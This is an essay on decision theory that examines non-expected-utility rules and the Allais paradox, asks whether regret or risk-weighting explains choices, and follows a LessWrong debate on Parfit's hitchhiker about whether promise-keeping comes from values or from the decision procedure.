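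The strongest theorem in favour of expected utility, proved by the economist Peter Hammond in 1988, says that an agent must satisfy independence if she always treats the same remaining problem in the same way, whether she meets it alone or as part of a larger one. If her preferences are also continuous, she maximizes expected utility at each point where she could learn something, though it takes further assumptions to show that she uses a single utility function throughout. The resolute agent doesn't meet Hammond's condition, because she keeps her $1,000 when that was her plan but would buy the ticket if someone offered it to her when she had no plan. The theorem therefore supports the post's claim, since it shows what follows from a demand about planning and doesn't show that every other scoring rule is incoherent.

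I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before she chooses, provided that looking changes nothing else and all her options remain open. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that an agent who violates independence and hasn't committed to a plan can prefer not to look. Our agent is an example. If she has to choose between the ticket and the cash before the coins land, she chooses the cash and values her position at $250. If she can wait and see, she knows she will choose the ticket, and she values her position at nothing.

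The appendix gives short proofs of two results about agents who commit to a plan. One is that such an agent can't suffer a sure loss compared with refusing every offer, if she foresees a finite series of offers and always prefers one plan to another when it is at least as good in every case and better in some. This is correct, since she would have preferred refusal to any plan that did worse in every case. But the median rule doesn't meet the second condition. An agent who follows it is indifferent to a free seat belt that removes a 1% chance of death, although wearing the belt is never worse and sometimes much better.

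If one plan does worse than another in every case, and there are finitely many cases, its median outcome is also worse, so an agent who chooses by median outcome won't choose it. Whether an agent can safely ignore improbable cases depends on the rule for ignoring them. An agent who drops every case with a probability below one in a million has nothing left to compare in a lottery with ten million tickets. Discarding only the ends of the distribution avoids this problem. Houshalter's claim that any scoring function will do, as long as it gives a finite answer, is too broad, because some functions prefer a plan that is worse in every case.

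The other result is that free information can't hurt an agent who chooses her whole policy in advance. For every option she had before, she now has a policy of choosing it whatever she learns. The information only adds policies to her list, so the best score on the list can't fall. This result also holds if a policy's score doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
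|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | earlier and later choices agree | earlier and later choices agree | no conflict between the plan and later preferences |
| Median, or ignoring the ends of the distribution | can lose money whatever happens | may pay to lose an option or avoid information | no sure loss if she foresees every offer, but must sometimes act against her present preferences |

The top row assumes that nobody is predicting the agent's plan. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor rewards the agent based on her whole policy, so before the toss an expected utility maximizer wants to be someone who pays, but she refuses once she has lost. She therefore sometimes still needs to commit in advance. In ordinary problems, though, expected utility is the only one of these rules that lets an agent reconsider at every step without being exploited.

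### Is this also a choice for convenience?

When Armstrong proposed averaging quantiles, a commenter asked how we would tell a good compromise between the median and the mean from a bad one. Houshalter replied that the answer was "somewhat subjective" and depended on what humans want. In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter suggests that an agent has two functions, one for how much she likes each outcome and another for how much she likes each distribution of utilities, and that there is no universally correct choice for either.

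Changing the decision rule invites the same objection as changing the utility function. If an agent sets n at 10,000 because that makes her refuse muggers and wear seat belts, she can't cite those choices as evidence for her rule. But changing her utilities also changes the standard her procedure has to meet. She can change her rule without changing that standard, so the new rule may fail to meet it.

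An agent can test a new decision rule against her other judgements about gambles, as long as she made them before she knew what the rule recommends. Maximizing median utility fails badly. It recommends accepting a 49% chance of death for $10 and going without fire insurance, but hardly anyone would take that gamble and most homeowners want the insurance. Ignoring only events below a low probability threshold does better on both, but someone who thinks a dangerous path stays dangerous however we divide it up should reject a threshold for individual events. If she cuts off the ends of the distribution instead, she has to plan ahead and stick to her plans, which she may or may not find reasonable.

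Each of these rules is still timid, reckless or non-transitive, the three options that Beckstead and Thomas described. The median agent refuses the devil's trades as soon as her chance of the extra years would fall below one half, however many years he offers, and an agent with a threshold refuses once it would fall below the threshold. Both are timid, like an agent with a ceiling on her utility, though they stop at different points.

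Changing the decision rule sometimes amounts to changing the utility function. A commenter on *Mean of quantiles* described an agent who thinks every life counts equally but scores gambles in an unusual way. Using the curve from the last section, she could convert each number of lives n into 1 − e^(−n/k), average the results, and convert the average back into lives. With k at 200, she values a 99% chance of saving 2,000 people the same as saving about 920 for certain, so she would rather save 1,000 for certain. She makes exactly the same choices as an agent who maximizes expected utility and whose utility function has a ceiling. If utilities only encode preferences, these are two descriptions of one agent. A realist would say they describe different people, and would ask whether she really cares less about the two-thousandth life than the first.

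No relabelling of this kind works for the median rule, because it violates independence and so no utility function could make expected utility agree with it in every choice. An agent who switches to the median rule will accept gambles she would have refused before, such as the stunt for $10. If she switches only so that she can refuse the mugger, she has given up some of her preferences for the sake of convenience, even though she still ranks every sure outcome as she did before.

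## Can redescribing outcomes save expected utility from the Allais paradox?

An agent who violates the independence axiom can lose money to a clever dealer. Yet many sensible people violate it in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Defenders of expected utility often reply that Allais left something, such as regret, out of his outcomes. Adding it changes the utility function, so we need to know whether they are correcting a description of what people want or making up values to protect the theory.

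### Allais's two choices

Suppose a contestant must choose between gambles A and B and then, separately, between C and D.

| | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utility function over money fits both preferences. If she prefers A to B, then

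u(1M) > 0.89u(1M) + 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0). If she prefers D to C, then

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M), which contradicts the first result. The contradiction holds no matter how quickly extra money loses its value to her.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, use an extra gamble to show how this pattern violates Independence. The gamble is a ticket that pays $5 million with a chance of 10 in 11 and otherwise nothing. A gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, B gives her an 11% chance of the ticket, and both give her $1 million in the other 89% of cases. C and D offer the same 11% chances but give her nothing in the other 89%. According to Independence, her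 choice between the million and the ticket should not depend on what happens in that 89%.

Allais thought she had good reasons to consider it. A million for certain is so large a gain that it may be wise not to risk it, however small the risk. In the second choice she will probably get nothing anyway, so she may as well try for the larger prize. He also argued that a 1% chance of nothing matters more on its own, as in B, than when it raises an existing chance from 89% to 90%. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was writing about "the rational man" and not the "real man", so pointing out that people often make mistakes doesn't answer his argument.

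Yudkowsky thinks people who choose A and D are making a mistake. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he recommends comparing how much the first million would improve your life with how much another four million would. In Allais's gambles, someone should choose B and D if they think the extra four million would add more than a tenth as much as the first million, and A and C if they think it would add less.

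### Adding regret to the outcomes

Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0 for the contestant, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.5. B then has an expected utility of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.04, while A has an expected utility of 1. D has an expected utility of 0.15, while C has 0.11. So she should choose B over A and D over C.

But if she chooses B and wins nothing, she will know that she could have had a million. We could therefore split "nothing" into plain "nothing", which still has a utility of 0, and "nothing after giving up a sure million", which has a utility of x. B is now worth 1.04 + 0.01x, which is less than 1 only if x is below −4. D is still worth 0.15, because she never had a sure million to give up. So if x is below −4, she maximizes expected utility by choosing A and D.

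The regret then has to be more than four times as bad as winning a million is good, because she has only a 1% chance of feeling it.

Schwarz doubts that regret explains every case. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he asks you to imagine making Allais's choices near the end of your life. The draw will take place in secret after your death, and the money will go to your children. Nobody will feel regret, but if you like predictable outcomes you might still choose A and D. He suggests adding "incurred avoidable risk" to the outcome instead of regret.

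That label applies to B's two prizes as well as to getting nothing, since the contestant took the risk whether or not it paid off. If it lowers the utility of all three outcomes by the same amount, any reduction greater than 0.04 makes her choose A. Adding a pleasant feeling of certainty to A would have the same effect if it raised A's utility by more than 0.04. So the size of the change needed depends greatly on what we add.

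Even 0.04 is a lot for a brief feeling, since it is 4% of the value of going from nothing to a million. In Yudkowsky's version of the paradox, the game happens only a minute after the choice. He grants that certainty helps people make plans, but there is little to plan in a minute, and the benefit should grow smoothly with confidence rather than jump at 100%. He also accepts that people may simply value feeling certain, but he warns that someone who gives this feeling a large utility is claiming that her emotions while deciding matter more than what she is deciding about. That could be true when she buys a stuffed animal, but is much less plausible when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

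Yudkowsky concedes that it isn't "mathematically improper" to value such emotions, but he also says that valuing them "genuinely does not fit" expected utility, because probabilities are supposed only to weight utilities, not create new ones. The two remarks are compatible if we distinguish outcomes that consist only of money from outcomes that also include feelings, because only a utility function over the second kind can value the feelings. In *Allais Malaise*, another essay on the paradox, he tells readers who care more about satisfying their intuitions than about money to do whatever they want.

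His warning is a good reason to doubt large utilities for passing feelings. It applies less to the dying parent, who will never feel regret and may not care about a minute of comfort, but dislikes gambling with the children's money.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak leaves the utilities alone and changes the evaluation rule. She thinks an agent must decide how much weight to give to what happens in the better cases and how much to what happens in the worse ones. Her rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-weighted expected utility, works as follows:

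1. List the gamble's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to get at least that.
3. For each better outcome, work out how much utility it adds to the one before. Multiply this by r(P), where P is the chance of getting that outcome or a better one.
4. Add everything up.

In symbols,

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

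The risk function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so the agent is cautious.

With r(p) = p², B starts at 0. The contestant's 99% chance of getting at least a million adds 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and her 10% chance of getting five million adds 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.005. The total is 0.9851, so she prefers A. The table compares this with the first repair, using −5 as the utility of "nothing after giving up a sure million".

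| | Expected utility | Expected utility with regret at −5 | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.9851 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Choices | B and D | A and D | A and D |

Buchak's rule can also separate two kinds of caution. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to risk having none. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. If they maximize expected utility, both must get less utility from the second cup than from the first, which is wrong about the second person. Under Buchak's rule, the first person can have r(p) = p and get no utility from the second cup, while the second person has r(p) = p² and gets as much utility from the second cup as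 from the first. Both then value the coin toss half as much as the certain cup, the first person because of their utilities and the second because of their r.

The economist Matthew Rabin found another problem with explaining all caution by the shape of the utility function. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110, no matter how rich she was. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, however large. Roughly, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth means that with each extra $210 she has, the utility of a further dollar falls by at least an eleventh. Even an enormous fortune therefore adds only a limited amount of utility.

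But r(p) = p² doesn't fit every version of the Allais paradox. Yudkowsky's version first offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, then a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. He reports that most people choose the sure million and then the 45% chance. With r(p) = p², going from 100% to 90% multiplies the weight of the prize by 0.81, and so does going from 50% to 45%. The contestant must therefore choose the larger prize both times or the smaller prize both times, whatever her utilities are. Buchak could use a different risk function, but if we chose a new one for each problem, her theory would fit anything too.

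Her rule violates Independence, so an agent who follows it has to foresee the offers she will get and stick to her plans, as other agents who violate the axiom do. But the agent can keep her utilities as they are. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, defend a similar approach with the example of a balance whose arms differ in length. A light object can outweigh a heavy one on this balance, but we don't conclude that either object's mass has changed. Likewise, an option might have the same utility in every situation even though people treat it differently depending on what they compare it with. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove also point out that giving an option a new name in each situation makes it hard to predict choices in one situation from choices in another.

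### Which differences should count?

Sometimes redescribing an outcome is clearly right. In a case from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child directly. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than both. But she cares about fairness, so an accurate description of what she wants has to distinguish "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" from "Ben gets the treat because I chose him".

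We need a way to distinguish the mother's case from one in which a theorist adds whatever details make the choices fit expected utility. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The mother can then distinguish a fair toss from favouritism, because fairness is a good reason for a preference. Someone who values $20 more if she won it on a Tuesday can't treat the day as part of the outcome, unless it matters for some further reason.

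Broome's proposal limits redescription, but it needs a theory of which preferences are rational, and expected utility doesn't supply one. Followers of Hume, who think reason can't condemn a basic desire, would allow every distinction between outcomes, so for them redescription would again have no limit.

The principle also makes the Allais paradox impossible to use as evidence against expected utility. If it is rational to mind having given up a sure million, we must split the outcome, and the contestant's choices satisfy Independence. If it isn't, we mustn't split the outcome, and her choices violate Independence but are irrational. Allais and his critics would still disagree about whether her choices are rational, and we would have to settle that before applying the principle.

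Another difficulty is that some people care about things they have no good reason to care about. A contestant may be foolish to be miserable for years after losing a sure million, but if she would be, she will want to avoid it. If we merge the two outcomes because her regret is irrational, we describe the values she ought to have instead of the ones she has. So Broome's principle may help us judge whether her preferences are reasonable, but it isn't a reliable guide to what they are.

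Redescribing outcomes also makes their utilities harder to measure. We measured the traveller's utility for Bangkok by comparing it with gambles between other cities. To do the same for the mother, we would need a gamble between "Abbie gets the treat, but not by chance" and "Ben gets the treat, but not by chance". No such gamble is possible, because whoever won the treat would have won it by chance. Broome himself raised this worry about preferences over impossible things. Schwarz accepts it as a real drawback, since it undermines both von Neumann's method of measuring utility and the argument from his theorem.

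Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative in the 1960s. They replaced gambles with statements that leave open which outcome happens, such as "one of the children gets the treat, but not by chance". The mother can compare this with other possibilities even if nobody could offer it to her as a lottery. But we can't learn such preferences just by watching her choose, and they usually don't determine a unique set of utilities.

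### Does a rock maximize utility?

If we may redescribe outcomes freely, expected utility theory no longer rules anything out. We can give "nothing after giving up a sure million" any utility x. A very low x explains choosing A and D. We can also explain B and C, the reverse of the usual pattern. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1.05. C then has an expected utility of 0.11, compared with 0.105 for D, and B beats A if x is above 0.5, which it might be if the contestant loves having been daring. The other two combinations, A with C and B with D, are consistent with the theory without any redescription.

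We can do the same for a rock. If each outcome is a complete history of the world, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the rock does exactly what it does in reality and 0 to all the others, so the rock maximizes its utility by lying on the ground.

Baccelli and Mongin make a similar complaint about a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle slice of cake when there are three, and the smallest when only the two smaller ones are left. This violates the rule that if you choose a slice from a larger selection, you should still choose it when one of the others is removed. If we call the slices "the largest" and "the next to largest" instead, she always takes the next to largest and no longer breaks the rule. But that is only because the two plates no longer hold the same options under these descriptions, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

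They also complain that people who redescribe outcomes often do it incompletely and make no use of existing theories of regret. When they applied theories of regret and disappointment themselves, they could keep the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's pattern, but not both. Our −5 does both only because we chose it for this pair of choices and didn't say how much anyone would regret anything else. Baccelli and Mongin think principles such as Broome's don't remove these defects.

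One reply to the charge of emptiness is that a good description should be simple. "It stays where it is unless something moves it" describes the rock better than any utility function, which would have to list everything the rock does and would add nothing. For a chess player, though, "She wants to win" is a short description that helps us predict her moves in positions she has never seen. A list of her past moves would be much longer and wouldn't help us predict the next one.

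Simplicity can't settle every case, because people may have complicated values, and habits or rules sometimes describe people better than goals do. But we often have other evidence of what people believe and want. Schwarz notes that we can safely assume players in a world chess tournament want to win and can see where the pieces are. Given these beliefs and desires, a player who gives away her queen for nothing has failed to maximize expected utility. We could say she secretly wanted to lose it, but we would need a reason to believe that.

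Schwarz would therefore keep the expected utility rule and put limits on the utility function instead. He cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who restated Buchak's theory this way. With the contestant's numbers, one way is to subtract a risk penalty from every outcome of a gamble: 0.0549 for B, 0.0979 for C, 0.135 for D and nothing for A. The expected utilities then equal Buchak's scores. As with Zynda's relabelled beliefs, nobody could tell from the contestant's choices which description was right. A single risk function determines all these arbitrary-looking penalties, so the restated theory makes the same testable predictions as Buchak's.

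It may be hard to treat regret in the same way. Schwarz reports that Mongin and Baccelli (2020) call the idea "utterly unpractical" in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, and says they may be right. He thinks it may be easier, for some purposes, to define utility over material goods alone and change the decision rule.

### How could we tell whether the regret is real?

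If regret explains the contestant's choice of A, she should change her mind when we remove the regret and keep the money and probabilities the same. Schwarz's secret draw after death removes the regret in this way. If she then chooses B, that supports the regret explanation. If she still chooses A, she may dislike risk itself, and adding regret to the outcomes would misdescribe what she wants.

We could also check whether the same amount of regret explains her other choices. Suppose we find from gambles that never involve a sure million that $5 million has a utility of 1.5 for her. We then offer her A or a version of B with a smaller chance of nothing, always keeping the 10% chance of $5 million. She refuses until the chance of nothing falls to 0.5%, when she no longer minds which she gets. At that point

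0.10 × 1.5 + 0.895 × 1 + 0.005x = 1,

so x is −9. Now we offer her $1 million for certain or some chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. If x is still −9, she should refuse unless that chance is above about 95%. If she happily accepts a 90% chance, the −9 was probably just a summary of her earlier choice.

A defender could reply that regret depends on the odds, and that losing feels worse when the chance of losing was 0.5% than when it was 10%. That may well be true, but the defender should specify how regret varies with the odds before seeing the agent's choices, because otherwise the defender could adjust the regret to fit any choices.

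Some evidence about her regret doesn't depend on her choices between gambles. We could ask people who gave up a sure prize and lost how they feel a month later, and compare their answers with those of people who lost but were never offered a sure prize. If the regret is worse than −4, then after losing, the contestant should also prefer a pill that cures it to a consolation prize of $5 million that leaves it untouched. Probably few people would say they'd prefer the pill, which is a reason to doubt that the regret is that bad.

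We can test the feeling of certainty in a different way, by raising the stakes. With the contestant's utilities, B is better than A by 0.04, so a minute of comfort worth 0.05 would explain why she chooses A. If the prizes mattered a hundred times as much to her, B would be better by 4, and a minute of comfort worth 0.05 would no longer explain choosing A. If she still chose A, the defender would have to show that her comfort had also become about a hundred times as valuable.

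Finally, we could show her that A and B differ from C and D only in what happens in the other 89% of cases, and ask whether she still wants to choose as she did. If she changes one of her choices because she now thinks it was a mistake, we don't need a regret term or a new rule. If she understands the argument and keeps both choices, they are harder to dismiss as a mistake, and we may learn from her reasons which repair describes her better. She might say that she would never forgive herself for losing the million, which would favor a regret term, or that she would make the same choices for her children even if they never found out, which would favor a new rule.

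## Do people keep promises because of their values or their decision procedure?

We could explain the contestant's choice of a sure million by adding regret to her values or by giving her a different rule for scoring gambles. Promise-keeping can also be explained in two ways. People often keep a promise when they could break it and lose nothing. They may dislike breaking their word, or they may care only about themselves and follow a decision procedure that leads them to keep it. If both explanations predicted the same behavior in every case, we could never tell whether a theorist who says people dislike breaking promises is describing their values or adding to them to protect a theory.

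### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which a selfish person would do better if others could trust her. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he is good at telling when people are lying. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a page on LessWrong, points out that the driver has ordinary motives, unlike the predictors in most such puzzles. He is selfish too, and he doesn't want the bother of taking her to small claims court.

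Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, each dollar counts as one unit of utility, and the driver has probability q of correctly predicting whether she will pay. He rescues her with probability q if her policy is to pay, and with probability 1 − q, the chance that he predicts wrongly, if her policy is to refuse.

- Policy of paying: q × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 999,000q
- Policy of refusing: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

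Paying is better if 1,999,000q is more than 1,000,000. This holds when q is above about 0.5003, so the driver only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates that if the driver is right 70% of the time, an agent who won't pay the $1,000 fare has a 70% chance of being left in the desert and can expect to lose $700,000. An agent who would pay can expect to lose $300,700.

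Once she reaches town, however, a selfish agent who reasons causally has already been rescued. Paying can only make her $1,000 poorer, so she refuses. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver probably leaves her there. A selfish agent who follows functional decision theory treats the driver's prediction as varying with her decision, even after she arrives. If he is right 99% of the time, as in the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, she pays because paying has an expected value of 989,010 and refusing has one of 10,000.

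An agent could also reason causally and pay because she would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise. The driver can see that she means it, so he rescues her too.

### SilasBarta and Perplexed

In 2010 two LessWrong members, SilasBarta and Perplexed, argued about which of these agents is more like us. The argument began with SilasBarta's post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, which used a more extreme version of the case. In it, the driver is Omega, a being who predicts perfectly and rescues only people who will give it one cent afterwards. Omega and the hitchhiker never discuss the payment.

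SilasBarta compared two explanations of why a survivor pays. Either she places some value on Omega having the money, or she values only her own benefit but has a decision theory that helps people survive situations like this one. He called the explanations "observationally equivalent" and preferred the second, because it doesn't assume that she cares about Omega for its own sake. He thought our ancestors had faced many similar situations, and that natural selection had left us with moral feelings that make us act in line with the better decision theory.

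Perplexed disliked examples with omniscient beings and preferred to keep standard decision theory. On this account, natural selection changed our values and made us bad at lying, but left our reasoning roughly as the textbooks describe it. The hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver studies her face and body language, judges that she is probably sincere, and takes her to town. She then pays because she dislikes breaking her promise more than losing the money. Perplexed added that economists could measure this dislike from people's choices, as they measure other preferences.

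SilasBarta replied that choices don't reveal a unique utility function. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or she may like both equally and think she is more likely to get the apple. He also pointed out that nobody promises anything in his version, so Perplexed would have to say the survivor wants to keep "a promise that was never received". Perplexed thought that version was too unrealistic to bother with, since natural selection would have worked on cases where people speak to each other.

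A third member suggested that people treat a promise as a constraint on what they may do, rather than as one more thing to weigh. Perplexed objected that this adds a second kind of entity to the theory when utilities are enough. Most people will also break a promise if the stakes are high enough, which suggests their dislike of doing so is strong but finite.

They also disagreed about whether Omega makes sense. Perplexed thought that an agent who chooses as if she could affect an earlier prediction must believe that information travels back in time. SilasBarta answered that the prediction and the choice have a common cause, just as someone who reads a program's code can predict its output without the output affecting them. Perplexed was happier with a version in which a motorist looks up the model of a robot whose battery is running out, learns that it doesn't return favours, and drives on.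 That story contains no paradox, because the choice that mattered was the designer's.

Natural selection could have made people pay by changing either their values or their reasoning. This weakens SilasBarta's argument from simplicity, which says that his explanation needs no extra assumption to justify its decision theory because everyone already accepts that natural selection shaped us. Accepting that does not commit us to his decision theory. One commenter suggested that evolution made the easier change, a "quick hack to the utility function". Another complained that SilasBarta never said which decision theory he meant. He answered that he meant any theory that gives benefits like the rescue as much weight as benefits that an act causes.

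An example that Perplexed used for another purpose supports this criticism. Once a bee has pollinated a red flower, the flower could save energy by giving it no nectar. But related flowers would do the same, and the bees would leave for the white flowers in the next field. Natural selection can therefore explain why the red flowers provide nectar, even though flowers have no desires or decision theory.

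Perplexed's position has a different weakness. When asked what "prefer to assume" meant, Perplexed claimed only that the assumption made a more useful model, not that it was closer to reality. If we add a dislike of breaking promises only because standard decision theory then gives the right answer, that answer doesn't support the theory. Perplexed needed evidence that people have this dislike in cases where the theory doesn't need it.

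### Parents and prisoners

SilasBarta applied the same pair of explanations to parents. The usual explanation is that parents make sacrifices because they value their children's welfare. He suggested, as a theoretical exercise, that they might instead value only their own welfare but be limited to decision theories that survive natural selection. Natural selection takes the place of Omega, because a person exists only if her ancestors looked after their children. He stressed that he wasn't denying that parents love their children. Perplexed again thought standard theory was enough, since parents plainly include their children's welfare in their own utility functions.

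One commenter proposed a way to test this. Parfit's hitchhiker pays the driver who rescued her, but she has no reason to pay a predictor who never gave her a lift. By the same reasoning, a selfish parent should feel no need to make sacrifices for her child if her own parents made none for her. If she makes them anyway, she probably values her child. SilasBarta largely accepted this for the first caring parent in a species that had always neglected its young, but thought his explanation was still simpler for later generations. But many people whose parents neglected them are devoted to their own children, and so are many adoptive parents.

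The same commenter later saw adults who don't want children as some support for SilasBarta's position. The commenter reasoned that if people valued children for their own sake, every adult of the right age should want some. This doesn't follow, because someone can **not** want a child and still want any child she has to do well. As Perplexed pointed out, her utility function need not change when the baby is born, because the birth changes the world the function evaluates.

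SilasBarta also discussed the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess. The table shows their prison sentences.

| | He stays silent | He confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 year each | 5 years for her, none for him |
| She confesses | none for her, 5 years for him | 3 years each |

If she cares only about her own sentence, she does better by confessing, whatever he does. He can reason the same way, so they both serve three years when they could have served one.

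According to SilasBarta, Yudkowsky argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that this story is misleading, because most of us would care about the other suspect and wouldn't want to betray him. The prison terms therefore leave out some of what we want, and it takes a very contrived story to make them cover everything. Perplexed agreed that the suspects' real utility functions would include a heavy penalty for betrayal. If a suspect felt that betraying her partner was as bad as 2.5 years in prison, confessing would be like serving 2.5 years instead of 1 when he is silent, and 5.5 instead of 5 when he confesses. She would stay silent either way, so she wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

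SilasBarta had agreed with Yudkowsky, but now suggested that the table might be accurate. The suspects could be entirely selfish and still stay silent because of how they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this could happen with an agent and her psychological twin, who she knows will reason exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects, since her choice can't affect her twin's. A functional reasoner realises that she and her twin will reach the same conclusion, and that $1,000,000 each is better than $1,000, so she cooperates.

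In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a way for selfish people to cooperate without being twins. He compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for her given what others do, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. The two can have the same values, but the constrained maximizer does better if others can usually tell which kind she is.

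Suppose half of all suspects are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and stay silent; otherwise both confess. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 10% of the time; otherwise both confess. A constrained maximizer then expects 1.4 years in prison with her own type and 3.2 with the other, an average of 2.3. A straightforward maximizer expects 2.7 years with a constrained partner and 3 with her own type, an average of 2.85. But if straightforward maximizers could fool constrained ones half the time, the averages would be 2.7 years for constrained maximizers and 2.25 for straightforward ones.

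Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer when this is the better disposition to have, and then rational to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares list him among the people who explored similar ideas, but the two theories can lead to different choices. If a partner in a prisoner's dilemma would stay silent no matter what anyone else did or thought, a constrained maximizer would too, but a selfish functional reasoner would betray him because his choice doesn't depend on hers.

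### How to separate values from procedure

SilasBarta's two explanations agree about his own example, in which Omega predicts perfectly and rescues only people who will pay, but we can change the example. Suppose the hitchhiker promises to pay a driver who gives a lift to everyone he finds, without predicting whether they will pay. She can break her promise without having put her rescue at risk. Or suppose she and the driver share no language, so she promises nothing, but she knows he rescues only people he thinks will give him $1,000. The table shows what four kinds of hitchhiker do if they reach town.

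| | Promise, and the driver predicts | Promise, but no prediction | Prediction, but no promise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the driver's welfare enough to give him $1,000 | pays | pays | pays | pays |
| Dislikes breaking promises, reasons causally | pays | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Selfish, follows functional decision theory | pays | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Selfish, reasons causally | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

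The first column doesn't distinguish the top three rows, but the middle two columns do. Perplexed came close to proposing this test by saying that we can distinguish what the driver gets because of a promise from what he gets because the hitchhiker likes him.

The second driver must really predict nothing, so his generosity can't depend on how hitchhikers behave. If he stops only because earlier hitchhikers paid him, a functional reasoner may think they decided the same way she does, and pay for that reason.

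We can also vary the fare. If the driver predicts correctly with probability q, a selfish functional reasoner should agree to any fare below 1,000,000 × (2q − 1)/q. Someone who dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing $5,000 will keep her word for any fare below $5,000, however well the driver predicts.

| Driver's accuracy | Selfish functional reasoner pays up to | Promise-keeper pays up to |
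|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | $5,000 |
| 51% | about $39,200 | $5,000 |
| 60% | about $333,300 | $5,000 |
| 99% | about $989,900 | $5,000 |

A real person might feel worse about breaking a bigger promise, but she has no reason to feel worse about breaking one just because the driver is better at reading faces.

Someone determined to explain everything by values could say that the functional reasoner reasons causally but hates to disappoint accurate predictors who have rescued her, and that her hatred grows with their accuracy exactly as the formula requires. Someone determined to explain everything by procedure could say that the promise-keeper is selfish but follows a rule against breaking promises for less than $5,000. Like the utility function we gave the rock, each explanation fits every choice, but only by copying the predictions of the explanation it replaces.

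There are facts about whether a hitchhiker would pay a driver who predicts nothing, and whether she would pay without having promised. If utilities only encode preferences, there may be no further fact about whether her values or her decision procedure made her pay, although one description is usually much simpler than the other. A realist will also ask what motivated her. SilasBarta conceded a lot to the realist when he told Perplexed that love is what motivates parents psychologically, even though they act as a selfish agent with a good decision theory would. A realist would say that such parents value their children, and that natural selection explains why.

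Neither writer ran an experiment, but SilasBarta cited studies, reviewed in Joshua Greene's dissertation, in which people defended a moral judgement about a story by pointing to a bad consequence. The researchers had written the stories to rule out any such consequence, yet people kept their judgement even though they couldn't explain it. SilasBarta thought they might be responding to benefits that their actions don't cause. But people who dislike a certain kind of act would also have no consequence to point to, so the studies fit both explanations.

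Better evidence comes from a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Leaving the $1,000 is like paying the driver, since in both cases the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on a prediction that the agent would do so. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay, while the most common view about the boxes is that the agent should take both.

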